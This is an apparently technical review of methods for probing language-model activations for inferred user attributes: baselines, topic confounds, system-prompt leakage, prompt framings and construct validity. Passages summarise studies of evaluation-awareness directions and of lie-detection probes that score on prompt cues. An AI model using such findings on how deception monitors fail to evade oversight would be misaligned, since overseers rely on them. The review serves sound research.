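Hewitt and Liang's control task uses random labels to test whether the probe itself has learned the task. They designed it for properties of single words, so each word in the vocabulary keeps the same random label wherever it appears. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones.

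To adapt this to user attributes, a researcher would shuffle the age labels among the conversations, retrain the probe with the same settings and test it on held-out conversations. The probe can fit the shuffled training labels very well because it has 5,120 weights, which is more than the number of conversations in any TalkTuner training set. Without a penalty on large weights, a linear probe of that size can usually fit any labelling perfectly. But memorised labels don't help with new conversations, so the held-out accuracy should be about 0.25. A higher accuracy would suggest an error in how the researcher scaled or split the data, and Braun uses random labels to catch such errors.

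A control with random labels does not detect a topic confound, because shuffling the labels breaks the link between topic and label. The age probe's selectivity would be 0.98 − 0.25 = 0.73, the same as that of Garg's word counter.

Another option is to run the conversations through a network with the same architecture but random weights, and fit the same probe to its activations. Garg cites work from 2018 and 2019 in which probes on random encoders reached high accuracy. Even random attention mixes the vectors of earlier words into the last token, so a probe may be able to recover which words occurred. If accuracy also rose with depth in an untrained copy of Llama-2-Chat, the rise in the trained model would not by itself be evidence of something learned in training.

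A probe can score higher on a trained model than on an untrained network even if the trained model represents nothing about the user, because training also teaches the model which words are related. A trained model places "pension" and "annuity" close together, so a probe trained on conversations containing only one of these words can classify conversations containing the other. An untrained network may also score below plain word counts, because it compresses a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens into a few thousand numbers. A researcher who used the untrained network as the only baseline could therefore overestimate what the trained model adds.

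### Adding activations to the word counts

Even when a control probe scores 0.91 and the word counts score 0.92, the activations may contain information that the word counts lack, because the two classifiers may make mistakes on different conversations. The model uses the vector at the last token to predict what comes next, so that vector may have lost information about some of the words while gaining information that isn't in the word counts.

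Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how much a model's activations improve prediction beyond a set of baseline features. The researcher trains one probe on the baseline features and another on the baseline features and the activations together, then compares their performance. In the original work, the baseline was the model's initial word vectors and the target was a linguistic property such as part of speech. Deeper layers added more than comparisons between an activations-only probe and a baseline-only probe had suggested.

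Garg used the method on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play. The baseline was a record of who had placed each disc, without the later colour changes. Adding the model's activations to this baseline lowered a linear probe's accuracy by 0.001 when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", but raised it by 0.18 when they were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. The model's activations therefore represented the colour changes in terms of "mine" and "theirs".

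Garg did not run this test on the TalkTuner conversations, which would be a natural next step. A gain there could still come from either a representation of the user or the model's better knowledge of synonyms, and a small gain could mean only that there was little room for improvement. None of these checks shows whether the model uses the information. Testing that requires an intervention such as amnesic probing, where researchers remove a property from the activations and look for changes in behaviour.

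### Baselines from the prompt

Some probing researchers now report their results as a margin over the text. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probed small models just before they answered 784 factual questions. One probe predicted whether the answer would be correct. Another predicted whether the model would refuse or make up a wrong answer. For each, Kazei fitted four baselines without activations:

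- a TF-IDF classifier on the question's words;
- a classifier on numerical features of the text, such as its length;
- the same numerical features plus the subject area;
- all of these plus the question's expected difficulty.

On Qwen3-1.7B, the correctness probe beat the strongest baseline by 2.4 points of accuracy, which is within the variation between test folds. The refusal probe beat its strongest baseline by 7.4 points on the same model and by 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. Both kinds of probe would have looked successful if compared only with the majority class. Kazei also notes a small bias in the probe's favour, because its score is the best of 29 layers while the baseline's is the best of four classifiers.

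Using the strongest of several baselines is sensible because more features do not always make a baseline stronger. In Braun's simulations, the baseline's accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57 as the number of features grew from 96 to 1,200, even though the underlying difference between the groups stayed the same. With a few hundred examples, the classifier could not estimate so many weights well. A test that took the probe's highest margin over this baseline then found a difference in 99% of cases where there was none.

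Simple text features can also predict properties other than user attributes with high accuracy. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that counts of words and short phrases identified harmful requests with an accuracy of 0.84 to 1.00. Probes exceeded 0.98 on the same task but often failed badly on datasets they had not been trained on.

### Separating topic from attribute

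To test for a topic confound, a researcher can group the conversations by topic and assign each whole group to either training or testing. If all the gardening conversations are in the training set, a probe that has learned to associate gardening with age cannot use that association on the test set. A random split cannot expose the confound, because the same topics appear in both sets.

Chen and colleagues' data could be split by topic, since GPT-4 identified 171 topics in the age conversations and 101 in the gender conversations. The text-only classifier would have to be tested on the same split as the probe, because the informative figure is the margin between them. Holding out topics would not remove cues that run across them, such as mentions of grandchildren or a generator's stock phrases. The result would also depend on how the topics are grouped. If "gardening" is in the training set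 and "allotments" is in the test set, much of the vocabulary carries over.

Matched pairs control for topic within the training data. *CG-Probes* (Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues, 2026) combined them with topic-held-out splits in a study of 79,658 Czech search queries from a cancer centre's website. The study searched the queries' text embeddings for directions corresponding to three kinds of risk: medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity. A probe trained on queries graded for risk could detect topic instead, because queries about liver metastases tend to be riskier than queries about parking.

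They therefore had a language model rewrite low-risk queries as high-risk ones on the same topic, with similar length and register. For each pair, they subtracted the vector of the low-risk query from that of the high-risk one, and then averaged the differences:

$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \bigl(\text{emb}(x_{\text{high}}) - \text{emb}(x_{\text{low}})\bigr)$$

The subtraction largely removes whatever the two queries share, including the topic, and averaging keeps what changes consistently with risk. Some high-risk queries had no matched partner, so Řeháček and colleagues subtracted an average of low-risk queries from them. There were no matched pairs for topic sensitivity.

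| Kind of risk | High-risk queries with a matched partner | Share of the variation in probe output explained by topic | Agreement with oncologists | Agreement between oncologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 79% | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Psychological urgency | 54% | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Topic sensitivity | 0% | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.82 |

The agreement figures are weighted kappas, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Without matched pairs, the probe mostly learned to separate clinical queries from administrative ones. This shows that a probe labeled as measuring one property can track a different one, though it is not a clean test of matching because a topic's sensitivity depends on the topic by definition. The probe's agreement figures are also biased somewhat upward, because the researchers chose the best embedding model and instruction using the same 90 or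 so real queries as in the final test.

A matched pair for user attributes would be the same request from a 24-year-old and a 70-year-old. Holmov and colleagues' constructed prompts come close, because they put cues for different attributes in front of the same 100 tasks. Matching rules out the topic as an explanation, but the two messages must still differ somewhere for the age to be inferable. If the difference is always a phrase like "I'm 70", a classifier that only counts words can learn it as easily as a probe can. This word-count baseline would then be as high as it was on the TalkTuner conversations, unless the test set also used cues that were absent from training.

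## Leakage from system prompts and added questions

A text-only baseline covers only the text the researcher gives it, and Garg computed the TalkTuner baselines from the conversations alone. But a probe reads activations that the model computes from its whole input, which may also include a system prompt (the operator's instructions, placed before the conversation), template markers and a sentence the researcher added at the end. If any of these reveals the label, a probe can score well even when the model has inferred nothing about the user.

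### Where the label can get in

The most direct leak is a system prompt that contains the attribute. Suppose a chatbot service stores facts about returning customers and puts "The user is a 70-year-old retired nurse" before every conversation. She asks for help with a spreadsheet formula, and an age probe outputs "older adult". The model may well represent her age, but it didn't need to infer it because the prompt stated it. An instruction to treat the user as a schoolchild would leak in the same way. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a second language model to answer questions about a model's activations and used it to uncover system prompts, so these prompts do leave recoverable traces.

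To check for leakage from a system prompt, the researcher deletes the prompt, or changes the user's stated age from 70 to 24, and reruns the same conversation. If the probe's output changes with the prompt, the label was coming from the prompt. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the role-play instruction before probing the conversations. Outsiders often can't run this check on a commercial product. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) considers agents that use stored information about a user to make decisions but don't make it accessible through the ordinary interface.

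A system prompt can also leak the label without mentioning it. If a researcher takes older users' messages from a pensions helpline and younger users' messages from a homework app, and keeps each service's system prompt, a probe can learn to tell the two prompts apart. Running every conversation under the same prompt removes this leak. Training a probe on the original prompts alone measures how large the leak was.

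Chen and colleagues used different system prompts for their two generators. GPT-3.5 received one sentence telling it to talk actively with the user and answer all questions. Llama-2-Chat received a much longer prompt that asked for safe, "socially unbiased" responses. This difference cannot reveal a user's class if both generators wrote the same mix of classes, and counting the labels per generator would show whether they did. The prompts may still have affected the text. The request for unbiased responses could be one reason Llama-2-Chat's gender conversations contain such weak gender cues, and deleting the prompt afterwards would not undo that.

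A sentence added before the reading leaks the label if its wording differs between classes, for example if "I think the age of this little user is" is used only for children. Chen and colleagues used the same sentence for every class of an attribute, so it could not leak the label this way. However, it may prompt the model to make an inference it would not otherwise have made.

### What the added sentence measures

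The reading probe uses the vector at the end of "I think the age of this user is", which can contain information from the whole conversation. Adding this sentence doesn't change the vectors for the conversation, because tokens cannot attend to later ones. The sentence is absent when the chatbot answers an ordinary request, so what the model computes at "is" doesn't affect the answer.

A successful reading probe shows that the model can gather evidence about the user's age when the text calls for it. It does not show that the model had already inferred the age, although a panel labelled as the chatbot's current picture of its user implies that it had. Similarly, a shop assistant may have noticed enough about a customer to guess his age when asked, even if she gave it no thought while serving him.

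The control probe is better evidence on this point because Chen and colleagues applied it at the end of the user's message, before the added sentence mentions age. It scored only two or three points below the reading probe on each attribute, so the added sentence did not create most of the information. But Garg's word counts scored higher than all four control probes, so the information at the end of the message might have been little more than a summary of its vocabulary.

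The two kinds of probe also seem to correspond to different directions. The control probes steered the model better, while the reading probes transferred better to Reddit comments. Chen and colleagues suggest that control probes steer better because they were trained on the many tasks that users request, whereas reading probes were trained only on the task of naming an attribute. If so, the direction used for the dashboard is partly specific to naming attributes.

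Two changes to the sentence could help show what it does. The first is to append "I think the favourite colour of this user is" instead and train an age probe at that point. If this probe does as well as the original, the mention of age was unnecessary. The second is to ask about a different person. After the message "I'm 24. Help me plan my grandfather's retirement party", a researcher could append "I think the age of this user's grandfather is" and apply the probe trained on "this user". If the probe's output switches from "adult" to "older adult", the probe detects whichever age the model is about to generate.

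Holmov and colleagues use the model's own multiple-choice answers as labels, but they take activations at the end of a conversation with no question attached. Their probes' scores on natural conversations therefore mean that the model's answer is partly predictable before the question is asked. However, their lower bound comes from probes on random vectors, and a word-count classifier trained on the same labels would be a much more demanding comparison. They also acknowledge that the answers may depend on how they ask the questions.

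### Asking the chatbot directly

Chen and colleagues compared their probes with directly asking Llama-2-Chat about the user. They tried putting the question in a user message, in a system message at the end of the conversation, and in the opening words of the chatbot's reply, which is known as prefilling. The prefilled text began "Based on the conversation, given the options", listed the classes, and ended with "I think the gender of this user is", which the model then had to complete.

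| Attribute | Chance, if classes are equal | Question in a user message | Question in a system message | Prefilled answer | Reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

An accuracy of 0.10 on a two-way choice is far below chance because refusals count as errors. Asked about gender, the chatbot declined to guess in 88% of conversations. If that rate applies to the 0.10 result, it answered in the remaining 12% and was right in

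$$\frac{0.10}{0.12} \approx 0.83$$

of those. For socioeconomic status it declined in 37%, and the same calculation gives 0.41 / 0.63, or about 0.65. These corrected figures are rough, since the chatbot may have answered only where the cues were strongest. They do suggest that most of the rise from 0.10 to 0.86 for gender reflects a greater readiness to answer. The fair comparison for the reading probe's 0.94 is then the prefilled answer's 0.86, which comes after almost the same words.

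Some of the remaining gap also comes from evasion. Even with a prefilled opening, the model sometimes continued with "neutral", "not specified" or a blank. Chen and colleagues examined one refusal with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's vector into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. The intermediate layers favoured the correct gender, but the last two layers replaced it. This is good evidence that the model can refuse to name an attribute it has inferred, but weaker evidence that it maintains a model of the user without being asked, because the question was already in the input.

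Refusals cannot explain the education results. Prefilling should make evasion harder, yet accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.45, while the reading probe scored 0.96. Like GPT-4, the model may have placed the boundary between school and college differently from the generators. A researcher could test this by fitting a small classifier to the model's probabilities for the three options, using the same training conversations. A score near 0.96 would mean that those probabilities contained the information and only the boundary differed. A much lower score would mean that the probe relies on something the model does not use when it answers.

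### Directions learned under one wording

A probe trained after a single sentence, or on a single style of introduction, may learn a direction that belongs to that wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this effect for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that present an ordinary request, and wrapped the same task texts in each. For test framing $i$ and ordinary framing $j$, the direction is the difference between two average activations,

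$$d_{ij} = \bar{h}(\text{test framing}_i + \text{tasks}) - \bar{h}(\text{ordinary framing}_j + \text{tasks}),$$

which gives 36 directions for each model.

Across ten models, directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. Directions from different pairs of framings had a similarity of 0.37. Only 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all framings.

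The choice of framing also changed the conclusions about models. Noël scored the directions on 400 separate prompts and correlated the scores with the size of four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair of framings, and was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for 15. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Adding more test prompts would hardly improve the comparison, because the models rank differently under different framings, but averaging over framings would improve it. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking needs about nine framings, on assumptions generous to the published results. Positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families, though the size of the effects varied considerably.

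The figure of 0.37 does not apply to the sentence Chen and colleagues added. Noël's two classes have the same tasks but different framing, so the subtraction leaves mainly the effect of the framing. Chen and colleagues' sentence is the same in every class, so most of its effect should cancel. Holmov and colleagues' constructed prompts are closer to Noël's design, because they put "I'm 70" or "I'm 24" in front of the same tasks. A direction learned from those prompts could largely reflect the phrases, which may be one reason the probes did so badly on natural conversations.

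It is still worth testing whether a reading probe works when the added sentence is reworded. A researcher could train it after "I think the age of this user is" and apply it after "The person writing this is probably aged". Each wording may shift all the vectors by a constant amount, so the researcher should first subtract the average vector for each wording. If accuracy still fell sharply, the dashboard would be displaying a direction specific to one sentence. Comparisons between models also need several wordings, because a model that seems to represent its users poorly may only respond poorly to the one prompt the researcher chose.

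### One system prompt for every class

Researchers cannot always delete a system prompt, because the behaviour under study may depend on it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested lie-detection probes by having three language models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The true answers all followed the assistant prompt and the false ones all followed a persona prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt.

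The researchers removed this shortcut by placing both answers to a question under the same persona prompt. Like Chen and colleagues' reading probe, one of the probes they tested is read after an added question, in this case "Did you lie?". On Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The AUROC of a probe that other researchers had trained on truthful and dishonest replies to identical prompts barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901.

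Losing a cue can only lower a probe's AUROC to chance, 0.5. At 0.328, the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones, so it must have been responding to something that favored false answers. Under a flat-earther's prompt, the true answer is less likely and also disobeys the instructions. In a separate test that set truth against obedience to a formatting instruction, the same probe scored 0.141. But obedience doesn't fully explain the problem, because on Gemma 4 31B this type of probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for such confounds but only 0.171 under the shared persona.

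For user attributes, the simplest version of this design gives every conversation the same neutral system prompt. Another version pairs prompts that give the user's age as 24 or 70 with conversations labelled "adult" or "older adult", in every combination. In the mismatched pairs, a probe that relies on the prompt and one that relies on the conversation give different outputs. A stored fact about a user's age is often better evidence than her choice of topic, so a model that favours the stored fact may still represent her accurately. The probe's output then shows which source that representation came from.

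The design is also less artificial for probing user attributes than for probing lies. Von Klinski and colleagues had to attribute statements to the model that it would not have produced under that persona, whereas a user's messages always come from outside the model. Only the assistant's replies would need to be removed or regenerated under the shared prompt.

### Users who change mid-conversation

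These problems combine in the informal replication on Llama-3.2-3B, in which one user hands over to another partway through a dialogue. The researcher trained the age probes on activations taken after the same added sentence that Chen and colleagues used, then used the layer 20 probe to measure how long the model took to respond to the change of user. Each dialogue had two messages from the first user, followed by three from the second. The researcher fed in one exchange at a time until the probe output the new user's age group, then counted the turns since the change. A reader of the write-up objected that the added sentence and the topic might both leak into the probe, and asked for F1 scores and for results on conversations unlike the training data.

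The sentence cannot have revealed the label, since it was the same for all four age groups, but it makes the quick response to announced handovers hard to interpret. When a child writes that his mother is taking over, "this user" at the end refers to the mother. A model that had tracked its user throughout the conversation would produce "adult" there, and so would a model that inferred the user's age only on reaching the sentence. Repeating the count with a probe at the end of the user's message would distinguish these two possibilities. Keeping the topic constant would address the other half of the objection.

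The counting rule may also make the model look more sensitive to adolescent users than it is, because the count stops at the first correct output. Switches to an adolescent registered immediately in every dialogue, announced or not. But in one unannounced switch from a child to an adult, the probe output "adolescent" well after the change, though no adolescent had taken part. The probe may classify a mixture of childish and adult text as adolescent. If it does so whenever the evidence is mixed, every switch to an adolescent will seem instant. Dialogues in which the user never changes would show how often the probe outputs "adolescent" by accident. The F1 scores that the reader asked for would also help, because a probe that overuses one class has low precision on it.

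## Whether different cues point to the same attribute

A probe that passes every check for leakage may still respond to only one kind of cue. Psychologists have long had this problem with questionnaires, where an anxiety score can depend on how the items are worded. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. The comparison tests whether different measures of the same trait agree (convergent validity) and whether a measure of one trait doesn't respond to others (discriminant validity).

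A gender probe has convergent validity if "I'm a woman", the first name Emily and a job as a midwife all move its output towards "female". The shifts need not be equal, because a job is weaker evidence than a direct statement. The probe has discriminant validity if its output doesn't change when the user mentions her income, her bad mood or the woman next door. But almost any fact about a person is slight evidence of gender. For example, a very old user is more likely to be a woman, because women live longer. A fair standard is that a cue should not move the probe's output further than it would move a well-informed reader's estimate.

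### Hobbies against stated identities

*Reading Between the Prompts* applies probes trained on one kind of cue to another kind. The researchers trained probes for three models on short introductions in which the user either states a group ("Hello, I'm a woman") or doesn't, with a "no information" class for those that don't. They read the probes after the same added sentence that Chen and colleagues used.

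After the introduction, the simulated user sends six messages from templates such as "I am really into {}. Do you have any recommendations?" The researchers filled the blanks with neutral items, such as bread, or with foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically linked to one group. They gathered 404 stereotyped items, mostly from social science articles, and built 14,000 conversations.

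The table covers users who did not state the attribute. It gives the percentage of conversations in which the probe predicted the stereotyped group after six messages, with the percentage for neutral topics in brackets.

| Group linked to the topics | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 92.6 (35.6) | 20.0 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Male | 71.9 (60.6) | 10.9 (0.3) | 10.5 (1.5) |
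| Asian | 98.8 (7.4) | 24.6 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Hispanic | 89.0 (0.0) | 53.8 (0.0) | 5.4 (0.0) |
| White | 26.3 (7.9) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Child | 99.8 (100.0) | 94.8 (90.4) | 35.5 (0.9) |
| Older adult | 21.2 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.0) | 2.0 (0.0) |
| High socioeconomic status | 66.1 (19.3) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

On Gemma, topics move the probes' predictions towards the same groups as statements do, but on OLMo they mostly don't. However, the Gemma probes also did badly on neutral topics, where the right answer was "no information". They classified 96% of those conversations as "female" or "male" and all of them as "child". Their training examples for "no information" were one-line greetings, which don't resemble conversations about bread and films.

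In other conversations, the user states one identity and then brings up topics stereotypically linked to another. Once a user has said he is a man, his interest in clothing design is almost no further evidence about his gender, so a representation of his gender should barely change. Each cell below gives the percentage of conversations in which the probe predicted the stated group, then the percentage in which it predicted the stereotyped group.

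| Stated group, then topics | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, female topics | 55.8 / 41.4 | 60.6 / 28.6 | 42.2 / 0.0 |
| Woman, male topics | 69.0 / 29.4 | 55.0 / 38.6 | 1.9 / 6.4 |
| Non-binary, female topics | 37.1 / 59.8 | 89.3 / 1.0 | 31.2 / 0.0 |
| White, Asian topics | 32.0 / 68.0 | 43.1 / 54.2 | 82.7 / 0.0 |
| Black, Hispanic topics | 23.9 / 74.2 | 99.2 / 0.8 | 67.6 / 8.9 |
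| Older adult, teenage topics | 89.5 / 6.5 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 77.2 / 0.0 |
| Low status, high-status topics | 90.3 / 9.7 | 94.0 / 0.0 | 49.5 / 0.0 |

With neutral topics, the Gemma and Llama probes still identified the user's stated gender correctly in 91% to almost 100% of conversations. The stereotyped topics therefore lowered their accuracy by between 30 and 44 percentage points. OLMo's results provide little evidence about stereotypes, because its probe correctly identified only 8.9% of users stated to be women even with neutral topics.

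Llama's answers cast doubt on the researchers' conclusion that stereotypes can override a stated gender in the model's representation of the user. When the women who had discussed stereotypically male topics asked "What is my gender?", Llama answered correctly 97.6% of the time, while the probe classified the user as female in only 55.0% of the same conversations. The model still had the stated gender. It may hold both that and a separate impression from the topics, or the probe may be mixing the user's gender with words associated with men. The topics did affect some of Gemma's answers to indirect questions, such as a request for a short biography with pronouns. After a non-binary user discussed stereotypically female topics, the share of these answers that mentioned only the female group rose from 13.5% to 26.3%.

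### Comparing cues by their effect on answers

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, tested whether names, dialect, conversation history and explicit statements are interchangeable signals of race and gender. They use "demographic probing" to mean adding a demographic cue to a prompt and observing how the answer changes, and they did not train classifiers or read the models' activations.

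The simulated users ask whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone has treated them illegally. For race, the researchers signalled "Black" or "White" with first names from three lists, a line such as "User is a Black male", or a real person's earlier conversation. They also translated the requests into African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and compared the translations with the unmarked originals. In all, they analysed 14.8 million prompts on Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

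For request $i$ and cue $c$, the effect of the cue is

$$d_i^{c} = \bar{y}_i^{\,c} - \bar{y}_i^{\,0}$$

where $\bar{y}_i^{\,c}$ is the average answer with the cue and $\bar{y}_i^{\,0}$ the average answer without it. If two cues for the same group are interchangeable, the requests on which one raises the answer should be those on which the other does too, and their effects should correlate strongly.

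| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different name lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Different sources of conversation history, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements, same race | 0.84 |
| Conversation history and other kinds of cue, same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue, same race | 0.49 |
| All pairs of different kinds of cue, same race | 0.66 |
| Same kind of cue, Black and White | 0.98 |

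The last two figures are the reverse of what Campbell and Fiske would expect, because the kind of cue affected the answers more than the race it signalled did. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the method does not measure one stable thing, and recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the results for each.

The 0.98 partly reflects the format of the prompts. Every name appears in a line that begins "MEMORY: User name is", and that line may change the answers regardless of the name. Explicit statements use a similar line, which could account for some of their agreement with names. A cleaner comparison would subtract the answer under a White cue from the answer under the matching Black cue, then correlate those differences across kinds of cue. The subtraction would largely cancel any effect of the format.

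The researchers came close to this when they compared average outcomes. For each of nine combinations of task and model, they divided the average outcome under Black cues by the average under White cues. In eight of the nine, the model clearly favoured one group under at least one cue and the other group under at least one other cue. An audit using a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

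Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to infer the user's race from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated their race, 9.7% when it was written in AAVE, between 8.6% and 35.6% when the cue was a name, and less than 2% when it was conversation history. OLMo2 never classified an AAVE writer as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of either other model. A cue can therefore affect a model's behaviour even when the model reports no racial inference when asked, although its activations might still encode one.

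Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on seven models in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, using six cues. They put names and explicit statements in either the system prompt or the user's message, and took conversation histories from either real people or a language model. The simulated users belonged to ten groups defined by age, gender or race, and their 1,666 questions covered health, law, salaries, benefits, politics and personal disputes.

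Weeber and colleagues found that answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. This result is not directly comparable to the much weaker convergence that Tonneau and colleagues found. Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, and most of the variation in those comes from the questions. For example, a surgeon gets a higher salary recommendation than a cashier under any cue. Tonneau and colleagues removed this variation by subtracting the answer given without a cue.

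When Weeber and colleagues looked for differences between groups, the cues disagreed. They tested 24 combinations of task and attribute for each cue.

- Explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences in 20.
- Real conversation histories produced them in 9.
- Names in the system prompt produced them in 1.

At least one other cue gave exactly the same pattern in only two of the nine cases where real histories made a difference. Counting significant results is a rough method, because similar effects can fall on either side of the threshold, but this cannot explain reversals. On the personal disputes and on writing tasks about political issues, conversation histories often gave lower values for White users than for Black users, while explicit statements did the opposite.

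The researchers suggest that models do not connect a user's history, or even a name, to the internal representation that an explicit statement of the attribute activates. They infer this from the models' answers, but a name could activate the same representation too weakly to change the advice. Testing the claim requires training a probe on explicit statements and applying it to names.

### Names, jobs and tastes

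Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did this with their probes for users who state their gender, race and class outright. They used US census records to find the 50 most common first names for each gender and the 50 most common last names among Black and among White people, then wrote 25 messages around each name. On Magistral, the gender probe separated male from female first names with an AUROC of 0.989, and the race probe separated the last names with 0.984. Weeber and colleagues' suggestion therefore appears to be wrong, at least for names. The results are still compatible with weak effects on answers, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and not on the size of the gaps between them.

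For 50 occupations, the researchers compared the probes' outputs with US labour statistics using Spearman correlations, which also depend only on order.

| Comparison | Qwen3 14B | GPT-OSS 20B | Magistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender output and share of women in the occupation | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Class output and hourly wage | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Another test used 59 items, including sports, foods, clothes and vehicles, that 398 Americans had rated in an earlier survey by how strongly they associated each with a gender, race or class. GPT-OSS put 80.3% of the item pairs in the same order as the survey for gender and race, and 68.3% for class, compared with 50% expected by chance. For class, it did no better than guessing on clothes (51.2%) and music (52.6%). The cues therefore converge well for gender but less consistently for class.

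Word associations could explain all of this. "Nurse" occurs near "she" and "her" more often than "plumber" does, so a model that had learned only which words go together would also order occupations by their share of women. In a sample of OLMo's training text, the share of women among people described as doing a job correlated at 0.80 with the probe's output for that job. The earlier survey came from a 2019 study of static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers. Those vectors also reflected gender, race and class, even though there was no user for them to represent.

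Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results would be the same whether the probes detected the user's likely gender or the gender associated with a word, because the cue in the test messages always describes the user, as in "I work as a nanny". The training prompts stated gender explicitly, so training did not penalise a probe for responding to "nurse". The prompts did include distractors such as a rich neighbour, and a probe that ignores a neighbour's wealth may also ignore a neighbour's job.

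### When the default hides the cue

Another informal replication of Chen and colleagues' probes, on Llama-3.2-3B, measured how small edits to a message change the probes' outputs. The gender probe assigns a probability of 0.94 to "male" for a neutral message. Converting each probability $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, recovers the probe's weighted sum and makes it easier to compare cues fairly.

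| Message | Probability of "male" | Log-odds | Shift from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 0.94 | 2.75 | – |
| "As a dad of three" | 0.996 | 5.52 | +2.77 |
| "As a mum of three" | 0.50 | 0.00 | −2.75 |
| "My husband and I" | 0.97 | 3.48 | +0.73 |
| "My wife and I" | 0.95 | 2.94 | +0.19 |

"Dad" and "mum" move the log-odds equally far in opposite directions. But "mum" appears to have eight times the effect of "dad" when the effect is measured in probabilities, because the probability of "male" starts at 0.94 and has little room to rise. "Dad" has no effect on the class label. A cue that moved the log-odds two units towards "female" would still leave the probability of "male" at 0.68, so a dashboard would still show "male". Label changes are also one-sided because the default is "male". Adding one emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from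 male to female.

The same problem affects the larger studies. Gemma's age probe classified every neutral conversation as a child's, so childish topics could not raise that share. Llama-3.1 and OLMo2 inferred "White" for nearly all of Tonneau and colleagues' unmarked prompts, so adding a White name could change few of the inferences. Researchers can avoid this by reporting each cue's shift in log-odds from a matched neutral message. The default itself is hard to interpret. The model may represent users as men by default, or the probe may give skewed outputs on messages without a gender cue because its training data contained hardly any.

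In the last two rows of the table, association and inference predict opposite results. A user who mentions her husband is probably a woman, but "husband" is a word for a man, so the shift towards "male" fits a probe that responds to the word. "My wife and I" also moved the output towards "male", which fits an inference about the user instead. These are single phrases with small shifts, and the replicator doubts that their order would hold up. A proper experiment could use a few hundred such phrases. The replicator also mentions separate tests in which every probe except the one for mood seemed to track the user, but gives no figures.

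### A factorial design

To separate these explanations, a researcher can independently vary the topic of the request, the gender that the cue signals and the person the cue describes. Some probing studies match messages by topic, which controls only for topic. The simplest version has eight messages, each combining one of four statements ("I'm a woman", "I'm a man", "My neighbour is a woman" or "My neighbour is a man") with one of two questions ("How do I knit a scarf?" or "How do I change my brake pads?"). A neighbour is a better choice than a friend or colleague, whose gender is some evidence of the user's own.

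Suppose that any effective cue shifts the probe's output by two units of log-odds. The table shows the shift towards "female", relative to a neutral message, if the probe detects only the topic, only the gendered word or only the user's gender.

| Cue | Request | Topic | Gendered word | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'm a woman | scarf | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| I'm a woman | brake pads | −2 | +2 | +2 |
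| I'm a man | scarf | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| I'm a man | brake pads | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| My neighbour is a woman | scarf | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| My neighbour is a woman | brake pads | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| My neighbour is a man | scarf | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| My neighbour is a man | brake pads | −2 | −2 | 0 |

A model that represents its user's gender might also treat knitting as weak evidence of it, which would add a small topic effect to every row. That effect should never outweigh the statement "I'm a woman".

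The informative quantity is how much more the gendered word matters when it describes the user:

$$B = \bigl(\bar{s}_{\text{I, woman}} - \bar{s}_{\text{I, man}}\bigr) - \bigl(\bar{s}_{\text{neighbour, woman}} - \bar{s}_{\text{neighbour, man}}\bigr)$$

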